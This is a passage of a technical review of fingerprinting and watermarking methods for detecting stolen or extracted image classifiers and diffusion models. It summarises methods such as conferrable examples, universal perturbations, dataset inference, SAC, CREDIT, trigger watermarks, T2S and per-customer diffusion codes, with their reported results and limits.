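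With 100 such pictures, Lukas and colleagues reached an AUC of 1.0 on ten retrained surrogate and independent models not used in the search, but the average match rates were less clear-cut. At the smallest ε, unseen surrogates matched 85% of the pictures and unseen independent models matched 42%. At the largest ε, they matched 98% and 75%. The conferrability score was nearly perfect on the 36 models but only 0.49 on unseen models at the smallest ε, so the search had partly overfitted. Lukas and colleagues expect a larger ensemble to help.

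The independent models scored far above the 10% match rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues give two reasons for this. The search tends to change a picture so that it is classified as something similar, such as a cat as a dog, and other models make the same mistake. Models trained on the same data also share some weaknesses.

The fingerprint still recognised copies made with three published extraction attacks, copies with a different architecture, and copies made by a thief who had true labels for half of the data. It failed when the thief used adversarial training from scratch. Those copies matched the target on only 15% of the fingerprint pictures, at an ε for which the threshold was 75%, and they were no less accurate than the target (89.75% against 89.30%). The fingerprint also failed when the thief adapted a network already trained on ImageNet, provided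 the thief had CIFAR-10 pictures to query with.

### One pattern for many pictures

An ordinary adversarial example reflects the boundary only in the neighbourhood of one picture. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a change that reflects the boundary as a whole. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of pixel changes that alters the label of almost any picture to which the owner adds it. The pattern v has to satisfy

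P[label(x + v) ≠ label(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

where x is a randomly drawn picture, δ is the tolerated share of failures and ξ is the largest permitted size of the pattern. The patterns in the experiments changed the label of more than 80% of pictures.

One pattern can work on so many pictures only because the boundary runs in related directions around them. Peng and colleagues found that surrogates inherit these directions. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, they computed many patterns per model and compared how strongly each model's patterns pointed along the target's main directions. By this measure, surrogates differed from the target about a third as much as independent models did.

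Computing a suspect's own patterns would require its weights. The owner therefore computes a pattern from the target and sends the suspect each picture twice, once without the pattern and once with it. The list of answers is the fingerprint:

F = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)]

Here f(x) is the suspect's full set of class probabilities. If the pattern also works on the suspect, the suspect's confidence in the original label drops sharply. To cover many parts of the boundary, the owner clusters its training pictures into 100 groups by their representation in the target's last layer and takes one picture from each.

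A small network called an encoder then converts each model's list of answers into a point. Training pulls the points for the target and its surrogates together and pushes those for independent models away. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their points, which is 1 when the points lie in the same direction. Peng and colleagues trained the encoder on only five surrogates and five independent models.

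The fingerprint was tested on dozens of other models for each dataset. The independent models' training data overlapped with the target's, which made the test fairly demanding. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates' average similarity to the target was at least 0.99 for every architecture, compared with 0.05 to 0.30 for the independent models. The gap was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, where the averages were 0.73 to 0.82 for surrogates and 0.24 to 0.29 for independent models. The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet.

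To judge a single suspect, the owner takes 20 fingerprints from different sets of pictures, using about 4,000 queries in total. The owner then uses a t-test to check whether the suspect's average similarity to the target exceeds that of known independent models by more than chance would explain. The test flagged every surrogate, and Peng and colleagues put their confidence above 99.99%. That figure is not the probability that the suspect is a copy, because with enough fingerprints the test would also flag an independent model that happened to resemble the target slightly more than the average one does.

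### Traces of the training data

Dataset inference, the test of dataset ownership by Maini and colleagues, can also detect extraction. They argue that every stolen copy contains some information about the target's training set, because the target's answers transmit it. The target's training pictures should therefore lie unusually far from the copy's decision boundary, as they do from the target's.

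Measuring that distance is harder when the owner can see only labels, so Maini and colleagues use a method called Blind Walk. The owner starts from a picture, keeps stepping in one random direction until the label changes, and records the distance travelled. The owner repeats this 30 times for each picture. A small network, trained beforehand on distances from the target, converts the 30 distances into one score, which tends to be lower for the target's training pictures than for others.

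The owner then scores equal numbers of its private training pictures and of public pictures on the suspect model. The null hypothesis is that the public pictures do not score higher on average. A one-sided t-test compares the gap between the two averages with the variation in the scores. A small p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, counts as evidence of theft. A large p-value is inconclusive.

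Pooling many pictures makes a weak signal usable. Maini and colleagues analysed a simplified linear classifier with 50,000 training examples and found that someone judging whether a single example was in the training set is right only about 53% of the time, but an owner who averages over the whole set is almost always right.

In the main experiment the owner revealed only ten training pictures. These are the p-values with access to labels alone:

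| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Distilled using the owner's training pictures | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Extracted from probabilities, using other pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Extracted from labels, using other pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

Extraction with other pictures weakens the signal, and on CIFAR-100 ten pictures were too few to detect it. The owner can compensate by revealing more pictures. About 40 were enough for the copy extracted from probabilities, or 20 if the owner could inspect the suspect model's weights. The independent model in the table was trained on separate data, but *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) later showed that the method can wrongly flag independent models whose training data come from the same distribution as the owner's.

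The walks also take many queries. Maini and colleagues put the total at under 30,000 for 100 pictures, or under 300 each, but Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *VeriDIP*, count 1,500 per picture. VeriDIP instead uses membership inference, which estimates from a model's answers whether a given example was in its training data. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it identified all the stolen copies while exposing fewer than five training pictures. On tables of personal records, which models memorise less, it had to expose dozens of records.

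### Relations between outputs

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, compare how a model's outputs relate to each other instead of comparing individual answers. Their method, sample correlation (SAC), assumes that two pictures with similar outputs in the target will also have similar outputs in a surrogate, even if the surrogate's outputs differ from the target's.

The owner sends n pictures to both models. For each model it fills an n × n table C, in which the entry for pictures i and j is the cosine similarity of their outputs:

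Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

The distance between the two models is the average absolute difference between their tables, and a suspect whose distance falls below a threshold counts as a copy. Suppose that three leaf pictures form pairs with similarities of 0.98, 0.38 and 0.42 in the target. A suspect with 0.95, 0.45 and 0.47 is at a distance of 0.03. One with 0.60, 0.80 and 0.72 is at 0.24. (Each pair appears twice in the table of nine entries, and the diagonal entries are always 1.)

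The choice of pictures matters too, because any two good classifiers relate ordinary pictures to one another in much the same way. Guan and colleagues propose two ways to choose them. SAC-w uses pictures that the target and several surrogates trained by the owner all misclassify. SAC-m cuts a patch out of one picture, pastes it into another and usually flips the result. Independent models tend to differ on these odd images, and SAC-m needs no other models to make the fingerprint. When the researchers used 100 ordinary pictures instead, the AUC for copies extracted from labels fell from 1.00 to 0.88.

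The tests covered four architectures, with five models of each for every kind of attack. SAC-w and SAC-m both scored 1.00 on ordinary extraction, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet. When the thief followed extraction with adversarial training, SAC-w scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, while SAC-m scored 0.92 and 0.91. Conferrable examples fell to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on Tiny-ImageNet under the same attack.

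SAC can also recognise a copy that the thief has retrained on different classes, as long as the copy returns probabilities. A method that relies on a specific label fails there because the label no longer exists, but the owner can still check which pictures get similar outputs from the suspect. If the suspect returns only labels, the owner has to substitute artificial probabilities that favour the returned label and divide the rest equally. SAC still recognised extracted copies this way, but its AUC was 0.0 for copies fully retrained on new classes, which means that every one of them scored as less similar to the target than every independent model did.

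The fingerprints take very different amounts of time to prepare. On CIFAR-10, SAC-m took 4.5 seconds, IPGuard about 8 minutes, SAC-w 40 minutes and conferrable examples 7 hours. But SAC-m still needs a threshold. Guan and colleagues suggest setting it midway between the average distances of known surrogates and known independent models, which the owner would have to train or find. They leave the best choice of threshold to future work.

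*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) extends the method to face recognition. According to *UniReFP* (2026), fingerprints for models that locate or outline objects in images remain largely unexplored, and existing methods assume that the suspect model has kept the target's output structure. The methods also transfer poorly to graphs, which have no pixels to brighten and no fixed grid for a universal pattern.

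### The same methods in other hands

Three of the four teams reported an AUC of 1.0 for their own method on extracted copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers. All three also tested IPGuard, and their results for it differ considerably.

| Experiment | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbations | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | 0.63 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.75 | – | 1.00 | – |
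| Guan and colleagues (labels only) | 0.81 | 0.83 | – | 1.00 |

The AUC of conferrable examples dropped from 1.00 to 0.83 when a competing team tested them. That team gave the thief half of the training data and used surrogates with four architectures, so its test may have been harder. It also had less reason to tune a rival's method. An AUC of 1.0 in this literature therefore shows that a method can separate one team's collection of models, but the AUC may be much lower on a new collection.

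*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a newer approach for cases where the suspect model's weights are public but the original's are not, such as when a company releases a model that it may have distilled from a competitor's paid service. The examiner needs neither the original's weights nor its training data.

### CREDIT and its certificate

In all these methods, the owner relies on a threshold that worked on known models. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call their method, CREDIT, the first certified ownership test against extraction. It sets the threshold by a formula and adds a mathematical bound on each kind of error.

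CREDIT compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents an input in one of its last layers. The verifier collects embeddings of the same pictures from the target and the suspect and estimates their mutual information:

I(U; V) = E[log( p(U,V) / (p(U) p(V)) )]

This quantity is zero if the two models' embeddings are independent, and it grows as they become more dependent. Nobody knows the probabilities p for a real network, so the verifier estimates the quantity from nearest neighbours, checking whether pictures whose embeddings are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

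The owner also changes the target. Before the service computes its answer, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the embedding. Shen and colleagues prove that no other model, stolen or not, can then share more than a fixed amount of information with the noisy target:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

Here n is the number of inputs, and Δ is the largest distance between the target's embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The threshold is a fraction of this ceiling:

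τ = β × [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η · d · |V|))]

Q is the number of queries that the owner assumes the thief made, d is the length of the embedding (1,024 in the experiments), and |V| is the number of test pictures (1,000 in the experiments). The constants ρ and η lie between 0 and 1. More queries should give a more faithful copy, so a larger Q raises the threshold. More test pictures and longer embeddings are supposed to make the estimate more precise, so they lower it. Shen and colleagues justify the formula by this intuition and do not derive it from the theorem. The threshold always lies between (1 − ρ)β and β, so the choice of ρ alone can change it substantially.

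On CIFAR-10, CREDIT's AUC was 1.0 for all four architectures tested. The noise reduced accuracy slightly:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, without and with noise | CIFAR-100, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95.70% → 94.67% | 80.48% → 79.90% |
| VGG | 92.18% → 91.68% | 77.41% → 76.71% |
| DenseNet | 93.33% → 92.58% | 80.34% → 79.29% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.90% → 94.67% | 78.72% → 77.50% |

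The competing methods did badly in the same experiment, with AUCs of 0.41 to 0.68 for IPGuard and 0.52 to 0.80 for universal perturbations. These results reveal little about the original methods, because Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of both. They report that these versions reduced accuracy, by up to 23 percentage points for universal perturbations on CIFAR-100, but as originally described, neither method changes the target. For IPGuard, they state that they assigned random labels to the fingerprint pictures "for watermarking", whereas the original records the labels that the target already gives.

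The test was also small. The AUCs for the competing methods are all values that nine surrogates and nine independent models per architecture would produce. A method that correctly clears all nine independent models could still have a false positive rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

The certificate is meant to make up for such limits. It states that the probability of each error shrinks exponentially as the number of test pictures grows. For a surrogate with an expected score of μ, the probability of missing it is at most

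exp(−2n(μ − τ)² / C²), with C = 2(2k + 1) log n

where n is now the number of test pictures and k is the number of neighbours in the estimate. The bound on false accusations has the same form. Each proof begins by assuming that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold, above it for a surrogate and below it for an independent model. The mathematics then limits only the chance that sampling error pushes the estimate across. If an innocent model's expected score is above τ, more test pictures make a false accusation more certain. Whether the two groups really fall on opposite sides is the question that an ownership test has to answer, and here CREDIT relies on experiments, as the earlier methods do.

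Even when the assumption holds, the bound is loose at the sample size that Shen and colleagues used. In their supplementary tests, a surrogate scored about 2.29 and independent models about 0.05. With a threshold midway between these scores, 1,000 test pictures and k = 3, the smallest value they tried, the formula allows a probability of about 76% of missing a surrogate, and the same of flagging an independent model. Lowering this to 5% would take about 24,000 pictures, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. The proof also assumes that a picture can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k others. This is true on average, but a picture in the middle of a cluster can be the nearest neighbour of many more. Correcting this would loosen the bound further.

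The independent models' low scores also don show that a rival's honestly trained model would score low. If it classified the same kinds of leaf, it could score much closer to a surrogate. Two competent classifiers for the same ten classes must share information, because each embedding reveals the picture's class. If they agree on 80% of pictures spread evenly over the classes, their true mutual information is at least 1.36, already above the midway threshold of 1.17. A score of 0.05 is consistent with models that learned some other task, and Shen and colleagues do define an independent model as one trained on unrelated datasets. The estimator may also understate the true value.

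CREDIT requires more access than the other methods, since the verifier needs the suspect's embeddings and most services that classify pictures return only labels or probabilities. It is also not a fingerprint in the strict sense, because it adds noise to what the service returns to every customer. The noise keeps the ceiling β finite so that the formula for the threshold works. It carries no identifying mark and can't make a copy easier to recognise, since adding independent noise to one model's embeddings can only reduce the information they share with another's. The proof doesn't seem to require that customers receive the noise, so an owner could apparently add it only when running the test and keep the service's full accuracy.

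## Can an identifying mark be trained into an image model?

An owner who can retrain a model can add distinctive behaviour to it instead of searching for behaviour it already has. Strictly speaking, the added behaviour is a watermark, not a fingerprint. In a classifier, the watermark usually identifies the model. In an image generator, each customer's copy can carry its own code, so a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who received it.

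### Trigger images

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and attackers plant them in other people's models. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor as a label-based watermark, which the owner plants in their own model. The owner assigns a random class to each of 100 abstract images, adds two of these trigger images to every batch of ordinary training pictures, and later checks how often a suspect model's answers on the trigger images match the assigned classes.

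The mark barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the marked classifier scored 93.81% and an unmarked one 93.42%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.67% and 74.01%. Both marked classifiers gave the chosen label on every trigger.

With 20 triggers and labels drawn at random from ten classes, an independent model has only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching them all, but a thief may erase part of the mark. The owner therefore also needs the probability of k or more matches, which is

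P(at least k) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 20

An independent model matches two triggers on average. It has a 4.3% chance of matching at least five and about a 7 in a million chance of matching at least ten. The owner could therefore set the threshold at ten and still catch a thief who had erased half the mark. Adi and colleagues' unmarked classifiers matched 7 of the 100 triggers on CIFAR-10 and 1 of 100 on CIFAR-100, close to the 10 and 1 expected by chance.

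The calculation doesn't hold when the owner doesn't draw each label separately. If all the triggers share one label, a classifier that happens to put such pictures in that class matches most of them. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, measured how often unmarked models match the triggers of several schemes. For each scheme, they tested 100 sets of 100 triggers on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and estimated the match rate that only 5% of cases would exceed. This rate was 15% for Adi and colleagues' scheme, almost exactly what the formula gives for 100 triggers, and 49% for a scheme called Noise. It was 53% for a scheme in which the owner trains the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, and an honest developer who uses adversarial training can produce a model with an even higher match rate without ever seeing the target.

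Random labels don't remove the problem entirely, because the owner draws them only once. Classifiers trained on similar pictures may well give the same abstract image the same label, so if the owner's random labels happen to match theirs, several of them would look stolen at once.

Adi and colleagues also have the owner publish a time-stamped commitment to each trigger and label in advance, so that nobody can record a model's answers and present them as a mark. Opening the commitments in a dispute reveals the triggers, and a thief can then retrain the model to remove them. An owner who expects several disputes can keep several trigger sets, or use a cryptographic proof that shows the match without revealing the images.

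Marks trained into a model from the start survived four kinds of fine-tuning with little loss. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and on CIFAR-100 they faded badly when the thief reset the last layer and retrained the whole network.

### Why extraction loses the mark

An extracted copy learns only from the target's answers, and a thief has no reason to send abstract images. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the consequence with a classifier small enough to write out. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a mark, so that the classifier also answers 1 whenever the second number is −1. With R(z) standing for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, one network that does both computes

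R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this reduces to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the right rule. At x₂ = −1 it reduces to x₁, which is positive, so the mark works.

A thief who uses only ordinary inputs as queries sees just the rule x₁ + x₂ − 1. Jia and colleagues extracted a copy that computed 0.96x₁ + 1.08R(x₂) − 1, which is nearly the same rule. At x₂ = −1 this is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and lacks the mark. They found a similar division in a small network for handwritten digits, where ordinary digits and digits with a white square in the corner activated largely different neurons.

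Their remedy is to make the network represent triggers and ordinary pictures alike. The triggers are pictures of one class with a small pattern added, which the owner labels as another class. During training, the owner measures how thoroughly the triggers mix with ordinary pictures of that second class:

S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

Here xᵢ is the network's representation of picture i in a given layer, j runs over the other pictures in the same group (triggers or ordinary pictures), k runs over all the other pictures, and T sets how quickly distant pictures stop counting. If a picture's own group supplies 90% of the nearby mass, the picture contributes −log 0.9, or 0.11. If the groups are evenly mixed, it contributes 0.69. The owner therefore trains the network to minimise

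classification error − κ × (sum of S over the layers)

where κ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for a more durable mark. A copy that learns to recognise the ordinary pictures should then learn much of the response to the triggers as well.

The table gives the share of triggers that drew the chosen label, after Jia and colleagues subtracted the rate for unmarked models.

| Data | Ordinary mark: target → extracted copy | Entangled mark: target → extracted copy |
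|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% → 0.3% | 99.9% → 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.8% → 9.0% | 87.8% → 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 98.7% → 3.6% | 96.5% → 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% → 7.8% | 25.7% → 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% → 8.3% | 67.9% → 21.6% |

Models trained on the two CIFAR collections barely learned the ordinary mark even before the theft, so those rows are little evidence of how extraction affects it. Jia and colleagues calculate that even at the 18.7% rate, fewer than 100 queries would be enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. The entangled marks lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, and by about 3 points on a deeper network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

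### The 2021 test and later marks

Designers had mostly tested their watermarks against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues ran eleven schemes, including entangled watermarks, against the same large set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it pushed the match rate below the scheme's threshold and reduced the copy's accuracy by no more than five points. The owner and the thief could each pick their best settings from a list, so that a scheme didn't fail just because of poor tuning.

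Each of the eleven schemes failed against at least one attack. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did. Extraction attacks could use the target's whole training set, which favored the thief.

Later papers are also critical of entangled marks. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers underestimated the danger of repeated extraction followed by removal, because entanglement incidentally weakens existing removal methods. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that copies extracted from a CIFAR-10 classifier kept 15% of the entangled mark when the service returned probabilities and 0.6% when it returned only labels.

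T2S simulates the theft during training. The owner starts with a marked target and an unmarked model that stands in for the stolen copy. In each round, the simulated copy is trained for a small step to match the target's outputs on ordinary training pictures. The owner then measures the copy's error on the triggers and works backwards through that step to find which changes to the target would have passed on more of the mark. The owner makes those changes while also training the target on its ordinary task. For CIFAR-10, the triggers were 500 pictures of trucks with an added pattern, labelled "frog".

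The next table shows the share of triggers that extracted copies matched, first when the thief saw probabilities and then when the thief saw only labels. The third row is SSW, an earlier rehearsal scheme that adjusts the trigger pictures in response to the simulated copy and then retrains the target on them.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pictures | 1.2% / 0% | 34.7% / 0% | 1.1% / 0% |
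| Entangled | 15.0% / 0.6% | 50.8% / 3.6% | 43.8% / 10.4% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.6% / 72.4% | 92.7% / 34.8% | 89.3% / 88.0% |
| T2S | 99.9% / 97.6% | 95.4% / 68.7% | 93.9% / 90.4% |

Unmarked classifiers matched at most about 0.3% of the T2S triggers, and the mark lowered the target's accuracy by at most half a point. Some recent methods lower accuracy more. *ComMark* (2025), for example, reports losses of 0.58 to 1.67 points on four image collections. The T2S mark also survived when the thief extracted a second copy from the first.

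Even the old stamped-picture mark survived one attack, in which the thief had no real pictures and queried the CIFAR-10 target with 20 million synthetic ones. The copy kept 85% of that mark. This fits Jia and colleagues' explanation, since synthetic queries probably reach regions that ordinary pictures never do.

T2S is weaker when the thief trains on true labels as well as the target's answers. Copies distilled with both matched 74% of the triggers on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five trials, and 81% on CIFAR-100. Mei and colleagues tried only three ways of removing the mark from a stolen copy: a second extraction, pruning and lower precision. The 2021 test was much broader, and several of the schemes that failed it had also looked robust in their designers' own tests.

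Marks written into the weights are open to forgery, since a thief who holds the weights can look for a key that seems to reveal the thief's own mark. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin derive a 256-bit mark from a secret key with a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same bits determine which weights carry the mark, so a forger would have to find a key that fits both the hash and the weights. If the examiner requires 88.29% of the bits to match, a forged key passes with a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸. Like other marks in the weights, this one requires white-box access and would not carry over to an extracted copy.

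### A code for every customer

A company that licenses an image generator to many customers may want to know which customer received a leaked copy, as well as whether the copy is its own. If every picture a copy makes contains a hidden string of bits unique to that copy, the company can read the string from the leaked copy's pictures and look up the customer.

In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) built such a scheme for Stable Diffusion. They call the code a fingerprint, although training puts it in the model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In the common latent version, it does this on a compressed representation, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result into pixels. Fei and colleagues put the code in the decoder because every picture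 passes through it.

They insert a small module just before the decoder's last layer. It computes

output = Conv₂( γ · Conv₁(F) + β )

where F is the picture in progress, represented by 128 channels of numbers, and Conv₁ and Conv₂ are layers that mix the channels. Two small networks convert a customer's 48-bit code into γ and β, which hold one multiplier and one offset for each channel. Different codes therefore shift the channels in slightly different ways, and the last layer carries the shifts into the pixels.

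At each training step, Fei and colleagues draw a new random code and have the decoder reconstruct a real photograph. A reader network then tries to recover the code from the reconstruction. They train the decoder, the reader and the two code networks together so that the picture stays close to the original and the reader makes few mistakes. To help the code survive later tampering, they also shift the decoder's weights slightly in the direction that damages the code most, and train the decoder to keep the code readable after the shift. After this single round of training, they need only a new γ and β to make a copy for a new customer.

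Across 32 codes and 32,000 pictures, the reader recovered 99.57% of the bits. The effect on picture quality was small, as measured by the usual metric, FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). FID rose from 23.26 to 24.03 for pictures generated from captions and from 19.92 to 22.18 on one of two editing tasks, and fell slightly on the other. Generating a picture normally took nearly five seconds, and the mark added 11 milliseconds.

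Fei and colleagues attribute a picture to a customer if at least 41 of the 48 bits match that customer's code. An unmarked picture that yields random bits would match a given code that well about 3 times in 10 million. But the owner searches the whole customer list, so the risk of a false match grows with the number of customers, from about 0.3% per picture with 10,000 to 27% with a million. In their test with 10,000 codes, they traced nearly every marked picture to the right copy and matched almost no unmarked pictures to any copy. A seller with a much longer list would need longer codes or several pictures from the same source.

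The code withstood ordinary handling fairly well. The reader recovered 92% of the bits after JPEG compression and 91% after cropping. If it recovers 90% of the bits and the errors are independent, about nine pictures in ten would reach 41 matches. Strong compression by neural networks lowered recovery to 75%, but it also visibly degraded the pictures.

Changes to the model damaged this code less than they damaged competing codes. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the reader still recovered more than 90% of the bits, about 7 percentage points more than without the training against tampering. The code also survived pruning, lower precision and added noise better than its competitors, except when the thief deleted half of the decoder's weights, which also ruined the pictures. Bypassing the module erased the code (the reader recovered 51% of the bits, no better than chance) but made the pictures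 much worse, raising the FID to 185.

These tests all start from the leaked weights. Fei and colleagues cite earlier work in which generators trained on marked pictures reproduced the mark. An extracted copy, which is trained on the original model's output, might therefore inherit a customer's code, but their own tests of stolen models cover only altered copies.

### When customers combine their copies

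Giving every customer a different code creates a weakness that a single shared mark doesn't have. Two customers can average the weights of their copies to produce a model that makes good pictures but whose code belongs to neither of them.

Two random codes agree on about half of their bits. The averaged model keeps those bits, and on the others each customer's version wins about half the time, so each customer should match 50% + 25% = 75% of the result. With more colluders, a simple guess is that each bit goes to the majority. That guess predicts Fei and colleagues' measurements closely:

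| Colluding customers | Match predicted by majority vote | Match measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 5 | 69% | 71% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 59% | 59% |

All of these averages are below the 85% that attribution requires. At a looser threshold, which wrongly accepts one picture in 10,000, the test still matched a picture from a two-customer blend to a given colluder 47% of the time. Older codes for films and music can be used to identify colluders, but Fei and colleagues doubt that 48 bits are enough to hold such codes.

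To make a blend of customers' copies useless, the owner rearranges the channels in each customer's module before delivery, rescales them and flips some of their signs. These changes cancel out within each copy. For example, a channel in one copy might pass through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, which multiplies it by 6. In another copy, the weights might be −2 and −3, which also multiplies it by 6. Averaging the two copies makes both weights 0, so the channel carries no signal. In the experiments, averaging two protected copies raised the FID from about 24 to 80. Three other ways of merging copies also ruined the pictures.

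The defence therefore spoils the blend but does not identify the colluders. It also depends on colluders being unable to undo the disguise. Fei and colleagues calculate that lining up two copies by trial and error would mean searching at least 128! × 2²⁵⁶ arrangements, but colluders may not need trial and error. From the paper's description, the module's two mixing layers appear to be the same in every copy before the disguise, so each row of weights in one copy's first layer should be an exact multiple of one row in the other's. Comparing every row in one copy with every row in the other takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 checks, and the ratios between matching rows would reveal the scaling and the signs. If that works, colluders could line up their copies before averaging them, and the protection would fail.

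### Identifying a generator without changing it

The owner can read a customer's code from one picture found online, without querying any service, so the code identifies the picture as well as the copy. Codes can't help an owner whose generator is already in circulation without them. For such an owner, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, propose TrajPrint, a fingerprint in the strict sense. It identifies only the model, so the owner can't use it to tell one customer's copy from another or to learn where a picture found online came from.

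TrajPrint uses the path, or trajectory, from the starting noise to the finished picture. If the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, adds no randomness of its own, the same noise always leads a given model to the same picture, while another model turns it into something else. The owner builds the fingerprint in three steps:

1. It hides a 48-bit message in an ordinary picture, using an existing watermarking network.
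2. It runs the generator in reverse from this picture, to find the starting noise that should lead to it.
3. It corrects that noise by gradient descent for 200 rounds, because small errors in the reversal destroy the message.

The correction minimises

message errors + 0.6 × difference from the picture + 0.05 × distance from the original noise

The last two terms keep the noise on the target's own path. Without them, the search tends to find noise that produces the message in any generator. To test a suspect model, the owner submits 20 such noises and reads the message from each resulting picture. The owner then uses a t-test to check whether the share of correct bits exceeds the 50% expected from guessing.

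In tests on five generators, the target recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the bits, while the other four recovered 53% to 59%. When Chen and colleagues started the search from random noise instead, the non-target generators recovered 66% to 77%, and the test would have falsely flagged all of them.

The 59% came from testing a fingerprint of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on version 2.1, with a p-value of 0.032. Chen and colleagues require a p-value below 0.001, so version 2.1 does not count as a copy. But if the score stayed at 59% over 100 pictures instead of 20, the p-value would fall below 0.001 and version 2.1 would count as a copy. It would be safer to compare the score with those of known independent generators than with pure guessing.

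Altered copies remained recognisable in most cases:

| Change to the stolen generator | Bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added layers | 92–96% |
| Fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which teaches the model a new subject | 92–96% |
| Lighter pruning | 91–97% |
| Heavier pruning | 71–86% |
| 16-bit precision, two formats | 90–100% |

Chen and colleagues report the pruning results inconsistently. Their text says they pruned 5% and 10% of the weights and that the lowest score was above 80%, but their table lists 10% and 20%, with a lowest score of 70.5%. Even 70.5% is well above the scores of unrelated generators. They fine-tuned only the three Stable Diffusion models, and none of the changes involved training a new generator on the target's pictures.

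The main obstacle is that the suspect service has to accept starting noise from the user, as some open tools for running Stable Diffusion do. A service that takes only a text prompt can't be tested this way. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step also markedly weakens the match.

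## Do complex fingerprints beat a simple comparison of mistakes?

Most classifier fingerprints require a gradient search, a pool of extra models, or both. Godinot and colleagues compared four published schemes with a method that uses no search. The owner takes ordinary pictures that the target model gets wrong, sends them to the suspect model, and counts how often it makes the same mistake. On two widely used benchmarks, this method detected about as many stolen models as the best of the four schemes.

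### Queries, representation and detection

To compare schemes that look very different, Godinot and colleagues split each into three parts: the queries the owner sends, the form in which the owner records the answers, and the rule that turns two sets of answers into a verdict. They call this framework QuRD, for query, representation and detection.

Fingerprinting schemes choose queries in four main ways. Uniform sampling takes pictures at random. Adversarial sampling alters pictures until the target model changes its answer. Negative sampling takes pictures that the target already misclassifies. Subsampling makes many variants of one picture, for example by masking patches of it. A few schemes instead train the queries or the representation together with the detector.

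The simplest representation is the list of a model's output labels or scores. A pairwise representation records the distance between a model's outputs for two related pictures. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, pairs each picture with an adversarial version, lists the distance between the model's outputs for each pair, and compares two models' lists by cosine similarity. A listwise representation compares every output with every other, as SAC does.

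To detect theft, the owner either measures a distance between the two representations or trains a classifier to classify them. Both approaches require outputs from unrelated models to set the threshold.

| Scheme | Queries | Representation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Adversarial | Labels | Match rate |
| Conferrable examples | Adversarial | Labels | Match rate |
| Universal perturbations | Adversarial | Probabilities with and without the pattern | Similarity after a trained encoder |
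| ModelDiff | Adversarial | Distances within pairs | Cosine similarity |
| SAC | Negative, or mixed pictures | Similarities between all answers | Distance between tables |
| MetaV | Trained with the detector | Raw outputs | Trained network |
| Comparison of mistakes | Negative | Labels | Match rate |

Adversarial queries dominate the literature, and designers have rarely combined two kinds of query.

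### What a shared mistake proves

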